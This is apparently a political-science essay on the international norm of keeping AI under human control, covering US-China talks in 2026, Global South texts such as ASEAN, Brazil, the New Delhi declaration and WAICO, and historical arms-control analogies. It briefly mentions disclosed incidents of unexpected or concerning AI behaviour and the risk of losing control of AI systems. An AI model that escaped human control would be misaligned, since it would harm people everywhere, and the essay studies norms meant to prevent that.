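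The Mythos scare was a strange reason to take up controllability, because people mainly feared that criminals or hostile states would use such models to break into computers. A model that obeys a hacker is still under human control, so preventing this misuse depends more on who has access to the model than on whether its operators can switch it off.

Later events were closer to the feared loss of control. By the September summit, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents of unexpected or concerning AI behaviour. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) links to the disclosure. Chinese experts had raised the subject before these disclosures. In May, one expert quoted on the new dialogue in the newsletter AI Safety in China wanted the two countries to assess loss of control over AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a cross-border risk.

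### Xi's speech of 17 July

Xi gave the keynote address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and, near the end, for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026).

The first phrase had appeared in 2021, but the second was new for Xi. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes in DigiChina that this was the first time he was known to have referred specifically to loss of control over AI. In January he had warned the Politburo about the same risk, but from future technologies in general. Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks", two of the three categories that the drafters of Framework 2.0 had used. So he was probably drawing on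 work by Chinese officials, who had absorbed the scientists' concerns, rather than reacting only to the year's news.

Arcesati isn't convinced that Chinese leaders worry about alignment the way AI safety researchers do. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal used human control in a wider sense that includes preserving human judgment and power. Lu offers a more commercial explanation. While Chinese models lagged, Beijing could treat the safety of those underlying models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones, China has more reason to look responsible to foreign customers and governments.

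Xi followed the new sentence about human control with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials generally use this language about American restrictions on chips and technology, and the Chinese delegation had made the same complaint in Geneva in 2024.

### The White House meeting of 24 September

The two governments held a first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi arrived in Washington, but only within their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). This is why both governments later referred to a "next" exchange.

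On 24 September, the presidents took different positions in public. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi told his hosts that both countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure AI is "always under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, 2026).

The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late the next evening, and China published its list of agreed outcomes on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each document. The table compares these passages and the foreign ministry's readout of the talks.

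| | American fact sheet | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, or SI | AI |
| Human control | Absent from the AI passage | Xi's own remark in the readout; absent from the AI outcome |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

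Neither the U.S. fact sheet nor China's own account of the AI agreement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes a promise of human control. Xi's sentence appears only where Chinese officials reported his views. The United States may have refused to make it a joint commitment, or China may never have asked. Either way, the two governments agreed in September only to talk and to warn each other.

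*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The list China published still called it AI. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about any commitment that only one government has published, including the one Bessent described after Shenzhen.

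### Did the dialogue meet by November?

The US-China AI dialogue had probably not met by 24 November 2026, at least in public. On 8 October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, and a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri, appeared on 24 November, after the summit, with a caption that describes the next round only as scheduled for that month.

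Neither government seems to have announced a session by early December. They could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as one, since it touched on AI and the American term, "exchange", is loose enough to include it. But two presidents with a full agenda can't settle how to test a model or when to report an accident. If officials met privately, the meeting has done little so far to strengthen the norm, because outsiders can't hold either government to what its officials said.

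The incident channel has similar problems. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through it, and EconoTimes adds that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. European regulators have already written such rules for companies. Washington and Beijing would find writing them harder, because an alert might reveal how advanced a secret project was, and the government receiving it might suspect a trick.

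Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, set out three topics for the November AI talks between China and the US in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that there had been too little time for specifics in September. First, it wanted the two countries to define a serious loss of control. Second, it wanted them to agree which events each must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one doesn't. A rule like that would pass Jurkovich's test, since anyone who read it could identify a violator. The third topic was participation by other countries, which Washington is unlikely to want. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could try out cooperation before the federal government did.

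Abiri's more direct proposal, in Caixin, is that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Without such a duty, the agreement would cover how the governments respond to an accident but not how developers act.

### Convergence or a shared phrase?

The main evidence for real convergence is how much the American position moved. An administration that had shown no interest in AI talks agreed to a dialogue within weeks of the Mythos scare and to an incident channel four months later. By 10 November, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is much closer to Xi's sentence than anything in the September fact sheet. The shift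 also fits Acharya's condition for localization, because Trump's officials still put innovation first but the incidents gave them a reason to think innovation might not be enough.

But the incidents can't explain the Chinese phrase, which is older than any of them, and the two governments still describe the danger differently. Xi links keeping AI under control to ending what he considers an abuse of national security. AsiaOne reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China therefore wants an end to a policy that the United States regards as protection. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whom AI Safety in China also cites, thinks both countries become less secure because each seeks safety in a technological lead that alarms the other.

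The incidents therefore better explain why the governments began talking again than why they used the words they did. The evidence is stronger for the view that each government gives the phrase its own meaning. Bessent himself warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. If the two governments agreed on a definition of loss of control, that would be good reason to revise this judgment, even if they still disagreed about chips.

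The cascade test gives a mixed result. A respectable number of states have endorsed some version of the norm, but only a few have companies that could build a system beyond human control, so most gave up nothing by signing. The states that matter are the United States and China, and both endorsed the Bletchley wording, which is more than campaigners against autonomous weapons have achieved in thirteen years. However, violations of this norm are much more dangerous than violations of the landmine ban, because a single developer that lost control of a sufficiently powerful system could harm people in every country that had kept the rule.

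Governments haven't needed mass campaigns at home to adopt the norm, though scientists pressed them for years and prominent Americans were calling for stricter regulation in the weeks before the September summit. This fits socialization fairly well, except that researchers have played much of the role that Finnemore and Sikkink expect of states and international organisations.

Breaches are the hardest part to judge. OpenAI reported its incidents as problems, which suggests that it accepts the norm, and a company that discloses a failure may be behaving better than one that stays silent. Since a loss of control can be an accident, blame should depend on whether the developer ignored a known danger or skipped a test. The EU and California have started to specify developers' duties when control is lost, but Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on which incidents they must report to each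 other.

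## How Global South governments adopted and rewrote these norms

If the United States and China agree on which AI incidents they must report to each other, the other 191 members of the United Nations will still have no right to be told. Most of those governments import their AI. They have still written a good deal about human control, usually borrowing language from UNESCO, Singapore, the EU or China, and they often want control over the foreign supplier as much as over the AI itself.

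### Five texts and their sources

In February 2024, ASEAN's digital ministers issued the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. Its wording is the easiest to trace, because Singapore had published the same terms and method for its own companies in 2019. A company that follows the guide estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, then chooses between "human-in-the-loop", "human-over-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop". "Human-over-the-loop" means that a person supervises the software, much as in the EU experts' "on the loop". "Human-out-of-the-loop" means that the software decides alone, which the guide accepts for low-risk uses such as product recommendations.

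Nothing in the guide is binding. Reuters reported in October 2023 that EU officials had been lobbying Asian governments to adopt rules like Europe's, while ASEAN sent its draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. ASEAN had preferred voluntary rules for decades before the guide, which would explain why it kept the content of oversight but not the legal duty, but so would a wish to attract technology companies. Turobov and colleagues add a strategic reason, which is that ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that none of them dominates. They also point to the region's 117 million informal workers, whom rules written for formal corporations tend to miss. For example, a rule that employers should appoint an overseer does little for a motorcycle courier who has no employer.

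Brazil's bill is much closer to European law, and its risk categories plainly come from the EU's AI Act. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up the following year. If the Chamber amends it, it must return to the Senate. The Senate's text gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review (*revisão humana*) of the decision, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

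The requirement for human review also has a precedent in Brazilian law. The country's 2018 data-protection law let people demand that a natural person review an automated decision. The government removed the words "natural person" before the law took effect, Congress tried to restore them, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that change in 2019. Brazilians kept a right to a review, but another computer could carry it out. The senators were therefore restoring a right Brazilians had lost as well as copying a foreign law. Unlike the EU's act, their bill also provides for payment to authors whose works companies use to train AI and bans autonomous weapons. But it exempts systems built solely for national defence, so it is unclear whom the ban would apply to.

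India's electronics ministry published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. The ministry adapted their seven principles, called sutras, from a committee of India's central bank. One of them, "People First", covers "human-centric design, human oversight, and human empowerment". Another puts responsible innovation ahead of cautionary restraint, other things being equal. The ministry lists loss of control as a risk, but it saw no need for a new AI law, so the guidelines create no new legal duties for companies.

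The African Union (AU) endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Its drafters adopted UNESCO's principle of human responsibility, but they wrote mainly about development, skills and African data. Turobov and colleagues find that AU documents present data sovereignty as a defence against "digital colonialism" and call for datasets that reflect African cultural identity. The AU's earlier Data Policy Framework went further. According to Timcke's *AI Regulation Paradigms and the Struggle over Control Rights*, it asserts collective rights over data that go beyond individual privacy.

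Collective rights fit well with ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa that holds that a person is a person through other people. European law gives an individual rejected applicant the right to a human reviewer. On a communal view, the village whose health records trained the software should also have had a say in whether to use it. But colonial history probably explains the AU's emphasis on data sovereignty better than ubuntu does. The union's 55 members include Egypt and Morocco, where ubuntu has no deep roots, while people in nearly all of them remember foreign companies taking something valuable.

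BRICS leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of that governance and stressed digital sovereignty, the right to development, fair competition and access to technology. China and Russia are members, so the statement is only partly a Global South text. Xi's 2023 initiative had already combined respect for sovereignty with a leading role for the UN, so it is a likely source, although Brazil chaired the group and had its own reasons to want both.

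| Text | Likely source | Kept | Cut | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide | Singapore's 2019 framework | Human involvement in proportion to risk | Nothing from Singapore's model; legal duties, compared with the EU | Room for national and cultural differences |
| Brazil's bill (Senate text) | EU AI Act; Brazil's 2018 data law | Risk categories, supervision, human review | Little | Payment for authors, a ban on autonomous weapons |
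| India's guidelines | A central bank committee; international AI principles | Oversight as a principle, loss of control as a risk | New legal duties | Public digital infrastructure, Indian languages |
| AU strategy | UNESCO's recommendation | Human responsibility and dignity | Nothing binding to cut | Data sovereignty, African languages, communal values |
| BRICS statement | Xi's 2023 initiative; UN texts | Safety as a general aim | Detailed duties on developers | The right to development, fair competition |

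Brazil's bill is the clearest case of localization because it is the only one of these texts that would let an outsider identify a violator. The Indian and African texts reduce oversight back to a general principle.

The addition of local languages matters for control because human oversight depends on them. A clerk in rural Bihar can't catch a system's mistake if its explanations are in English, and a claimant can't contest a decision she can't read. The EU requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, but takes for granted that the output is in a language they know. In much of Africa and India, someone must first build a dataset in the local language before a system can produce such output.

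### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and its Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the resulting declaration with a list of endorsers. The declaration opens with the Sanskrit maxim *sarvajana hitaya, sarvajana sukhaya*, which the ministry translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". It later includes the phrase *vasudhaiva kutumbakam*, "the world is one family". The declaration's seven themes are called chakras, and the summit's three broad aims are called sutras.

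Ninety states endorsed it, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Only 28 states and the EU had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The 90 states include China, Russia, Israel, Iran and all 27 EU member states, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had not endorsed the Paris statement.

That breadth required weaker language, as the section on "Secure and Trusted AI" shows. At Bletchley in 2023, governments warned of serious, even catastrophic harm and of AI systems departing from human intent. In New Delhi in 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Bletchley declaration gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility", while the New Delhi declaration refers instead to "industry-led voluntary measures". The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary"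 ten times and never uses "control", "oversight", "safety" or "risk".

Applying the localization test shows that the declaration keeps international cooperation and a general wish for trustworthy AI, but cuts every reference to human control and any specific responsibility of developers. It replaces them with cheaper access to AI resources, open-source applications, skills, energy efficiency and respect for national sovereignty. One product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may adapt.

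The Sanskrit maxims predate these changes, but they explain only the additions. "The world is one family" comes from the Upanishads and was a motto of India's G20 presidency in 2023, and the line about welfare echoes a Buddhist formula that All India Radio has long used. People who believe that welfare belongs to everyone will want everyone to have access. But a government that cares about everyone's welfare also has an excellent reason to warn about a disaster that could harm everyone, so the maxims don't explain the cuts.

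India's own guidelines, published three months before the declaration, mention both human oversight and loss of control, so the ministry that wrote them evidently saw no conflict between those ideas and Indian values. The omission from the declaration looks more like the result of bargaining. The US administration, which rejects global governance of AI, would have objected to duties on developers. India, as host, wanted both Washington and Beijing to sign, so it had to leave out whatever either would refuse. Its preference for innovation over restraint would have made this an easy concession.

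The declaration leaves out the norm of human control entirely, so it hasn't localized that norm. It instead contains a different norm, that countries with AI should share its benefits, which has wide but uneven support. The list includes 36 European states but only 12 African ones, and Nigeria and South Africa are both missing. Some absent governments may not have sent anyone, but the ratio is still odd for a declaration about including the excluded.

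### An organisation in Shanghai

China has gone beyond declarations by setting up an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are among the founders, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. A photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows Brazil's minister for public-sector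 management, Esther Dweck, at the signing.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the world's states, Xinhua reported. China became the first to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it on or shortly before 18 November, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

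The United States is not a member, and judging by the published breakdown of the founders, no EU country appears to be one of them. At least four of ASEAN's eleven members have joined. Pakistan signed in Shanghai but isn't on the New Delhi list, so rivalries within the Global South also affect which texts a government will endorse.

The official account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), summarises the agreement in a few lines. It says the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered principle", and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but it doesn't mention human control. The omission is surprising because Xi's speech in Shanghai the next day, which announced the organisation's creation, called for AI to stay under human control.

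China's state broadcaster CCTV reports that the agreement also has provisions on functions, structure, decision-making and membership. CCTV doesn't explain how members vote or what share of the budget China will pay. Both details would help show how much say the smaller members will have. Officials promised that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development or prevent it from working with others.

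Its planned work is mostly practical. CCTV describes training, joint research, matching countries that need technology with countries that have it, and support for the UN. RCC adds common technical standards, compatible systems and open-source software. The standards could later matter for control, because if engineers in 38 countries adopt a shared specification of a "controllable" system, they will also adopt someone's view of who should control it. So far, though, no published term of the agreement clearly prohibits a member from running an AI system that nobody can stop.

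Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi calling WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said only that China "portrays itself" as the voice of countries left behind. WAICO resembles norm subsidiarity, except that a great power proposed it and will host it. Its members may still gain a good deal from it.

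### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI each year without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every member state.

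The Dialogue's list of subjects includes "robust human oversight", a more explicit endorsement of the idea than anything in the published summaries of WAICO. But the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) confined both the Dialogue and the panel to the non-military domain. Neither can therefore address nuclear command or autonomous weapons, however much evidence the panel gathers on whether people can supervise fast machines.

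The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, a week before the signing in Shanghai. According to TNW, citing Reuters, the American delegation warned against heavy regulation, and the Chinese delegation presented its country's cheap, open-source models as a public good. A minister from a poorer country would have heard each delegation promote its own approach. Guterres also attended the Shanghai ceremony, where he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. He told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", an argument that supports the UN's forum better than it supports WAICO, which has 38 members.

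The two efforts could complement each other, with scientists at the UN identifying dangers and WAICO paying for the people and equipment to deal with them. They could also compete for the same few officials, because a small state with three people working on AI can't send them to Geneva, New York and Shanghai all year.

### Control over the supplier

Timcke uses the term "control rights" for the power to decide who shapes AI, for what purposes and for whose benefit. A handful of companies in the West and China hold most of that power, and the Global South, as a net importer of AI, has little. When he wrote, Africa had one member in the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 governments that works on responsible AI. On this view, the most important relation is between a country and the firm that supplies its AI, and a demand for human control that covers only the relation between a person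 and a machine leaves it out.

Suppose a hospital in Accra uses a foreign model to rank emergency patients, and a doctor approves each ranking. If the supplier updates the model overnight, the doctor may not know, and if the supplier withdraws it, the hospital has no rankings. The doctor is in the loop, but the supplier has most of the control. The Chinese and US governments also worry about this kind of dependence, but they can pay for a substitute.

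But sovereignty over suppliers protects the state, and whether it protects citizens depends on how the state uses it. Timcke sees this danger, and thinks China's state-led approach appeals most where nationalist elites regard themselves as the main agents of development, citing Ethiopia, Rwanda and South Africa. He wants governance that favours neither states nor corporations, but doesn't describe how it would work.

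Open-source models bring the two kinds of control into conflict. A ministry that has downloaded a model's weights can run it on its own machines, in its own language, and no foreign company or government can switch it off. This is about the best arrangement available for sovereignty but one of the worst for controllability, because the developer can't recall or correct the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Delegates at New Delhi and the founders of WAICO both favoured open source, and neither text deals with this problem. The benefit probably outweighs the risk for today's small models, though that judgment gets harder to defend as freely available models catch up with the strongest ones.

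### Who gains from safety rules, and who bears the risk

A related complaint is that safety rules help whoever is already ahead. Large companies can afford long evaluations and teams of lawyers that a start-up in Nairobi can't. Governments can also cite safety when they restrict chip exports. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) make the related philosophical argument that when powerful states export their AI laws, they also export their view of what is worth fearing. The experience of people elsewhere then doesn't count as knowledge about AI, which Gwagwa and Mollema call hermeneutical injustice. They cite African scholars who fear that gendered chatbots could impose new expectations on women, much as colonial rule did.

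They also suggest that even the "worst case" depends on culture. This seems right about companionship or the meaning of intelligence, where someone who starts from ubuntu may well give a different answer from an engineer in California. It is much less convincing about an AI system that disables a power grid, because nobody needs a particular philosophy to count that as a disaster.

The economic complaint also depends on the rules in question. The EU's heaviest duties apply only above an amount of computing power that very few companies use, so they burden the leading companies and spare a start-up in Nairobi. A rule that required the same paperwork from every developer would instead weigh most on the start-up. Gwagwa and Mollema themselves expect a lack of consensus on common rules to benefit mainly the countries that produce AI, at the expense of those that only buy it. They propose that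 countries agree through the UN on which harms and benefits count and how to coordinate standards.

Governments of countries without advanced AI models devote far more space in their AI texts to access than to controllability, even though other countries' models can harm them. Someone who misuses a model to break into banks can attack one in Lagos as easily as one in London, and the bank in Lagos may have fewer engineers to repair the damage. A loss of control could harm these countries too, which gives their governments strong reason to demand controllability from the few states whose companies could cause it.

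Weakness alone can't explain why these governments seek training programmes and cheap data centres instead of making demands that Washington and Beijing will ignore. The choice may be sensible, since such demands use up diplomatic time, while a training programme or data centre brings a benefit within a year. But many of the same governments have spent over a decade demanding limits on autonomous weapons from powers that ignore them, and the Latin American and West African communiqués are stricter than anything the great powers have offered.

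Acharya's concept of insider proponents, local actors who promote a norm from abroad, may explain why Global South governments took up limits on autonomous weapons more readily than red lines for advanced AI. The weapons campaign had member organisations in Costa Rica and elsewhere that could raise the issue with their own governments as a local concern. The scientists who promoted the red lines came mainly from North America, Europe and China, and they aimed at the governments that host the large developers. Few people in Accra or Lima had the standing and the time to make controllability a local cause. The UN panel could start to change this, since its members come from every region and some will return home with a stronger reputation and a report they can cite.

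## What helps a safety norm survive great-power rivalry

The norm of keeping humans in control of AI depends mostly on the few countries whose companies build the most advanced systems, though support from others, such as Ghana or Peru, would help. The two most important of those few countries are rivals. Past rivals kept some safety norms through decades of hostility but secretly broke others within a few years of signing agreements to follow them.

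If a norm has survived rivalry, governments should still affirm it, excuse or deny breaches instead of defending them, and behave differently because of it. *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (Simmons and Jo, 2019) similarly proposes judging a norm by the beliefs, rhetoric and actions of the states and other groups it addresses. Behaviour is the hardest of these to observe, but without it a norm that every government praised but ignored would count as a success.

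### How norms decay

Finnemore and Sikkink's cycle ends with a norm that hardly anyone questions. *Norm regress* (McKeown 2007) argued that even such a norm can lose its influence, an idea McKeown developed in a 2009 article. His case was torture in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. He described senior Bush administration officials as norm revisionists, who campaign against a norm much as norm entrepreneurs campaign for one. They presented torture as a necessary tool against terrorism, and many Americans came to accept it. McKeown expected that further torture by liberal states would endanger the international norm too. Charli Carpenter objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that he relied too heavily on the American public's apathy and had little evidence of how other governments reacted.

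*Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) examines how the CIA's secret detention programme affected the norm against torture. The programme held at least 119 prisoners, and forty foreign governments and Hong Kong cooperated with it. Yet no state withdrew from any of the three treaties against torture. After 2000, 26 countries formally objected when other states joined the UN convention with reservations that seemed to undermine it, which few had done before. The norm survived but weakened most among the governments that had helped the CIA, which appear to have committed more abuses afterwards.

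Panke and Petersohn put more weight on what happens after a breach. In a 2012 article they argued that norms erode when states violate them without penalty. The US National Intelligence Council's *US-Backed International Norms Increasingly Contested* (2021) reports a similar view among scholars, that failing to condemn violations does more harm than the violations themselves. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), Panke and Petersohn added that a norm's precision matters when its challengers are stronger than its defenders. Governments then abandon a precise norm if circumstances change, because they can't stretch it to fit. In stable circumstances they reinterpret a vague norm to cover less.

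Submarine warfare is one of their examples of a dead norm. Under a rule that the main naval powers accepted in the 1930s, a submarine had to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. The rule was precise but almost impossible to follow near enemy aircraft, and within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reply in *Why norms rarely die* that norms such as this one don't disappear. States modify or replace them, or the activity they regulate stops mattering, and wider bodies of rules keep the underlying idea available. This argument is convincing over a century, but the survival of the underlying idea did little to help merchant crews in 1942.

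### Disputes over application and over validity

Governments often argue about norms, and most of these arguments do no harm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. When governments dispute application, they accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there, and the argument often makes the norm clearer. Disputes over validity, in which some governments deny that anyone should be bound by the norm, are more damaging because they remove the basis for calling anything a breach. Violations then become more common, and fewer governments object.

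The 2008 dispute over Myanmar's cyclone was about whether the responsibility to protect applied. It left governments with a clearer rule that the doctrine does not cover natural disasters unless a government itself is inflicting massive harm on its people. In 2009, the General Assembly declined to reopen the doctrine.

By contrast, the ban on commercial whaling weakened over time. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, and under pressure from American sanctions all commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade. At first the whaling countries mostly argued about how many whales were left and what counted as research, but later they argued that whales were a resource like any other and that the ban itself was wrong. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

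*International Norm Disputes* (2023), a comparison of six norms, supports the distinction. It finds that norms tend to weaken when challengers reject their core claims, and stay robust when the dispute is about how to apply them and doesn't become permanent. In the four modern cases, challengers turned to attacking a norm's validity because they felt that international institutions were unfair. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered more, which is less reassuring for norms that depend on two great powers.

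While a dispute over a norm is going on, it can be hard to tell whether it concerns the norm's application or its validity. Bush administration officials said publicly that the United States did not torture, while their legal memos defined torture very narrowly and claimed that the president could override the ban. Schmidt and Sikkink call this covert validity contestation because, although it looks like a dispute over application, the core of the norm is that there are no exceptions. A government could treat human control the same way, affirming it in every speech while its lawyers defined "control" to include an approval a commander gave a month earlier.

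*Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, an essay on the same blog, Duck of Minerva, argues that even outright rejection can stabilise a norm, because a government that explains why it rejects a rule also has to say what the rule means. This may keep the norm's meaning clear, but it doesn't stop governments from breaking the norm, for example by allowing whaling.

### Five conditions

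This research and the history of arms control suggest five conditions that should help a norm survive rivalry, though none of the research was designed to explain why rivals in particular keep a norm.

1. Breaking the norm endangers whoever breaks it. Governments try to avoid harming themselves, and an accident at home does harm whether or not the rival behaves well. A government then has a reason to comply even if it expects the rival to cheat.
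2. Compliance gives the rival little advantage. Rivals care about who gains more, and not only about whether both gain. If a rule leaves the balance between them as it was, neither has much reason to drop it when relations get worse.
3. The wording lets each government claim the norm as its own policy. Leaders pay a price at home for seeming to give in to an enemy. They don't have to pay it if the text fits what they already say.
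4. Neither rival seems to own the norm. Governments suspect that an enemy's proposal is designed to help the enemy. They have less reason to suspect an idea from scientists, smaller states or their own officers.
5. A channel or organisation keeps repeating the norm. Officials leave office, and crises push old promises off the agenda. A regular meeting makes governments restate the norm and gives them somewhere to complain before they walk away.

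The National Intelligence Council expected major powers to keep upholding norms that benefit both sides, roughly as the first two conditions predict. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) supports the last condition. It compares the American challenge to the torture ban with African governments' challenge to the International Criminal Court after the court sought the arrest of Sudan's president in 2009. The African challenge grew more radical and spread, partly because the court and the UN Security Council did not respond to the complaints. The committee that oversees the torture convention allowed more room for argument, and the American challenge did not spread much beyond the United States. A channel therefore has to respond to complaints as well as repeat the rule.

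### The nuclear taboo

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, quotes him to show that American leaders were far from regarding the bomb as unusable. She defines the nuclear taboo as a shared belief that no one may use nuclear weapons first. No treaty among the nuclear powers contains such a rule.

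The nuclear taboo fits the first condition only in part, because Tannenwald finds that a tentative taboo had begun to form before the stalemate of the 1960s increased the fear of retaliation. It fits the second condition poorly, because the United States relied on nuclear weapons for its security and opposed the taboo for years. The pressure for the taboo came from a worldwide protest movement, the UN and states without nuclear weapons, which supports the condition about ownership. When the Soviet Union backed a petition to ban the bomb in 1950, American officials dismissed it as propaganda, and the cause did better once it no longer looked Soviet. Nuclear-free zones and other agreements then added to the places where a government would have to justify using the weapons.

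Researchers still disagree about how much of this restraint is moral. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) describes surveys in which Americans would support a nuclear strike on al-Qaeda if it worked better than conventional weapons. When other researchers repeated the survey and reminded people of the law against attacking civilians, the norm had more effect. Neither result reveals much about presidents, but historical evidence suggests Eisenhower held back in Korea partly because of how the public at home and abroad would react.

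Goddard and Larkin also warn that the conditions can change. The first condition depends on the technology, which keeps developing. Small, accurate nuclear weapons would do less damage, so a leader might fear the consequences less and find the civilian deaths easier to excuse.

### Incidents at sea

For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other by cutting across each other's bows and aiming their guns. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It forbids simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and shining searchlights at a ship's bridge to dazzle the crew. It also requires ships to use agreed signals and the two sides to meet every year.

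The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the strongest evidence for these conditions. A collision can sink either ship, and giving up dangerous maneuvers did not meaningfully weaken either navy. The negotiators preserved this balance by leaving out submerged submarines and the fixed minimum distance between ships that the Soviets had wanted. The rules did not seem to belong to either country, because naval officers from both had worked them out and based them partly on existing maritime law. During the Middle East war of October 1973, well over a hundred American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean with few serious incidents. The yearly meetings held under the agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

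The agreement meets every condition except the one about wording, because its wording is quite precise. For example, a captain can tell whether another ship is shining a searchlight on his bridge. When Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, the Soviet government replied that the Americans had entered its territorial waters. This was a dispute over how the agreement applied, and the agreement survived both the dispute and the end of the Soviet Union.

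### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature six weeks before the naval agreement. Its three official guardians were Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted the military was responsible.

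The norm passed the first two checks. Soviet diplomats affirmed it at every conference, and their government lied about the breach, which implies that it knew how others would judge the programme. The norm failed the third check for almost twenty years in the Soviet Union, where it mattered most.

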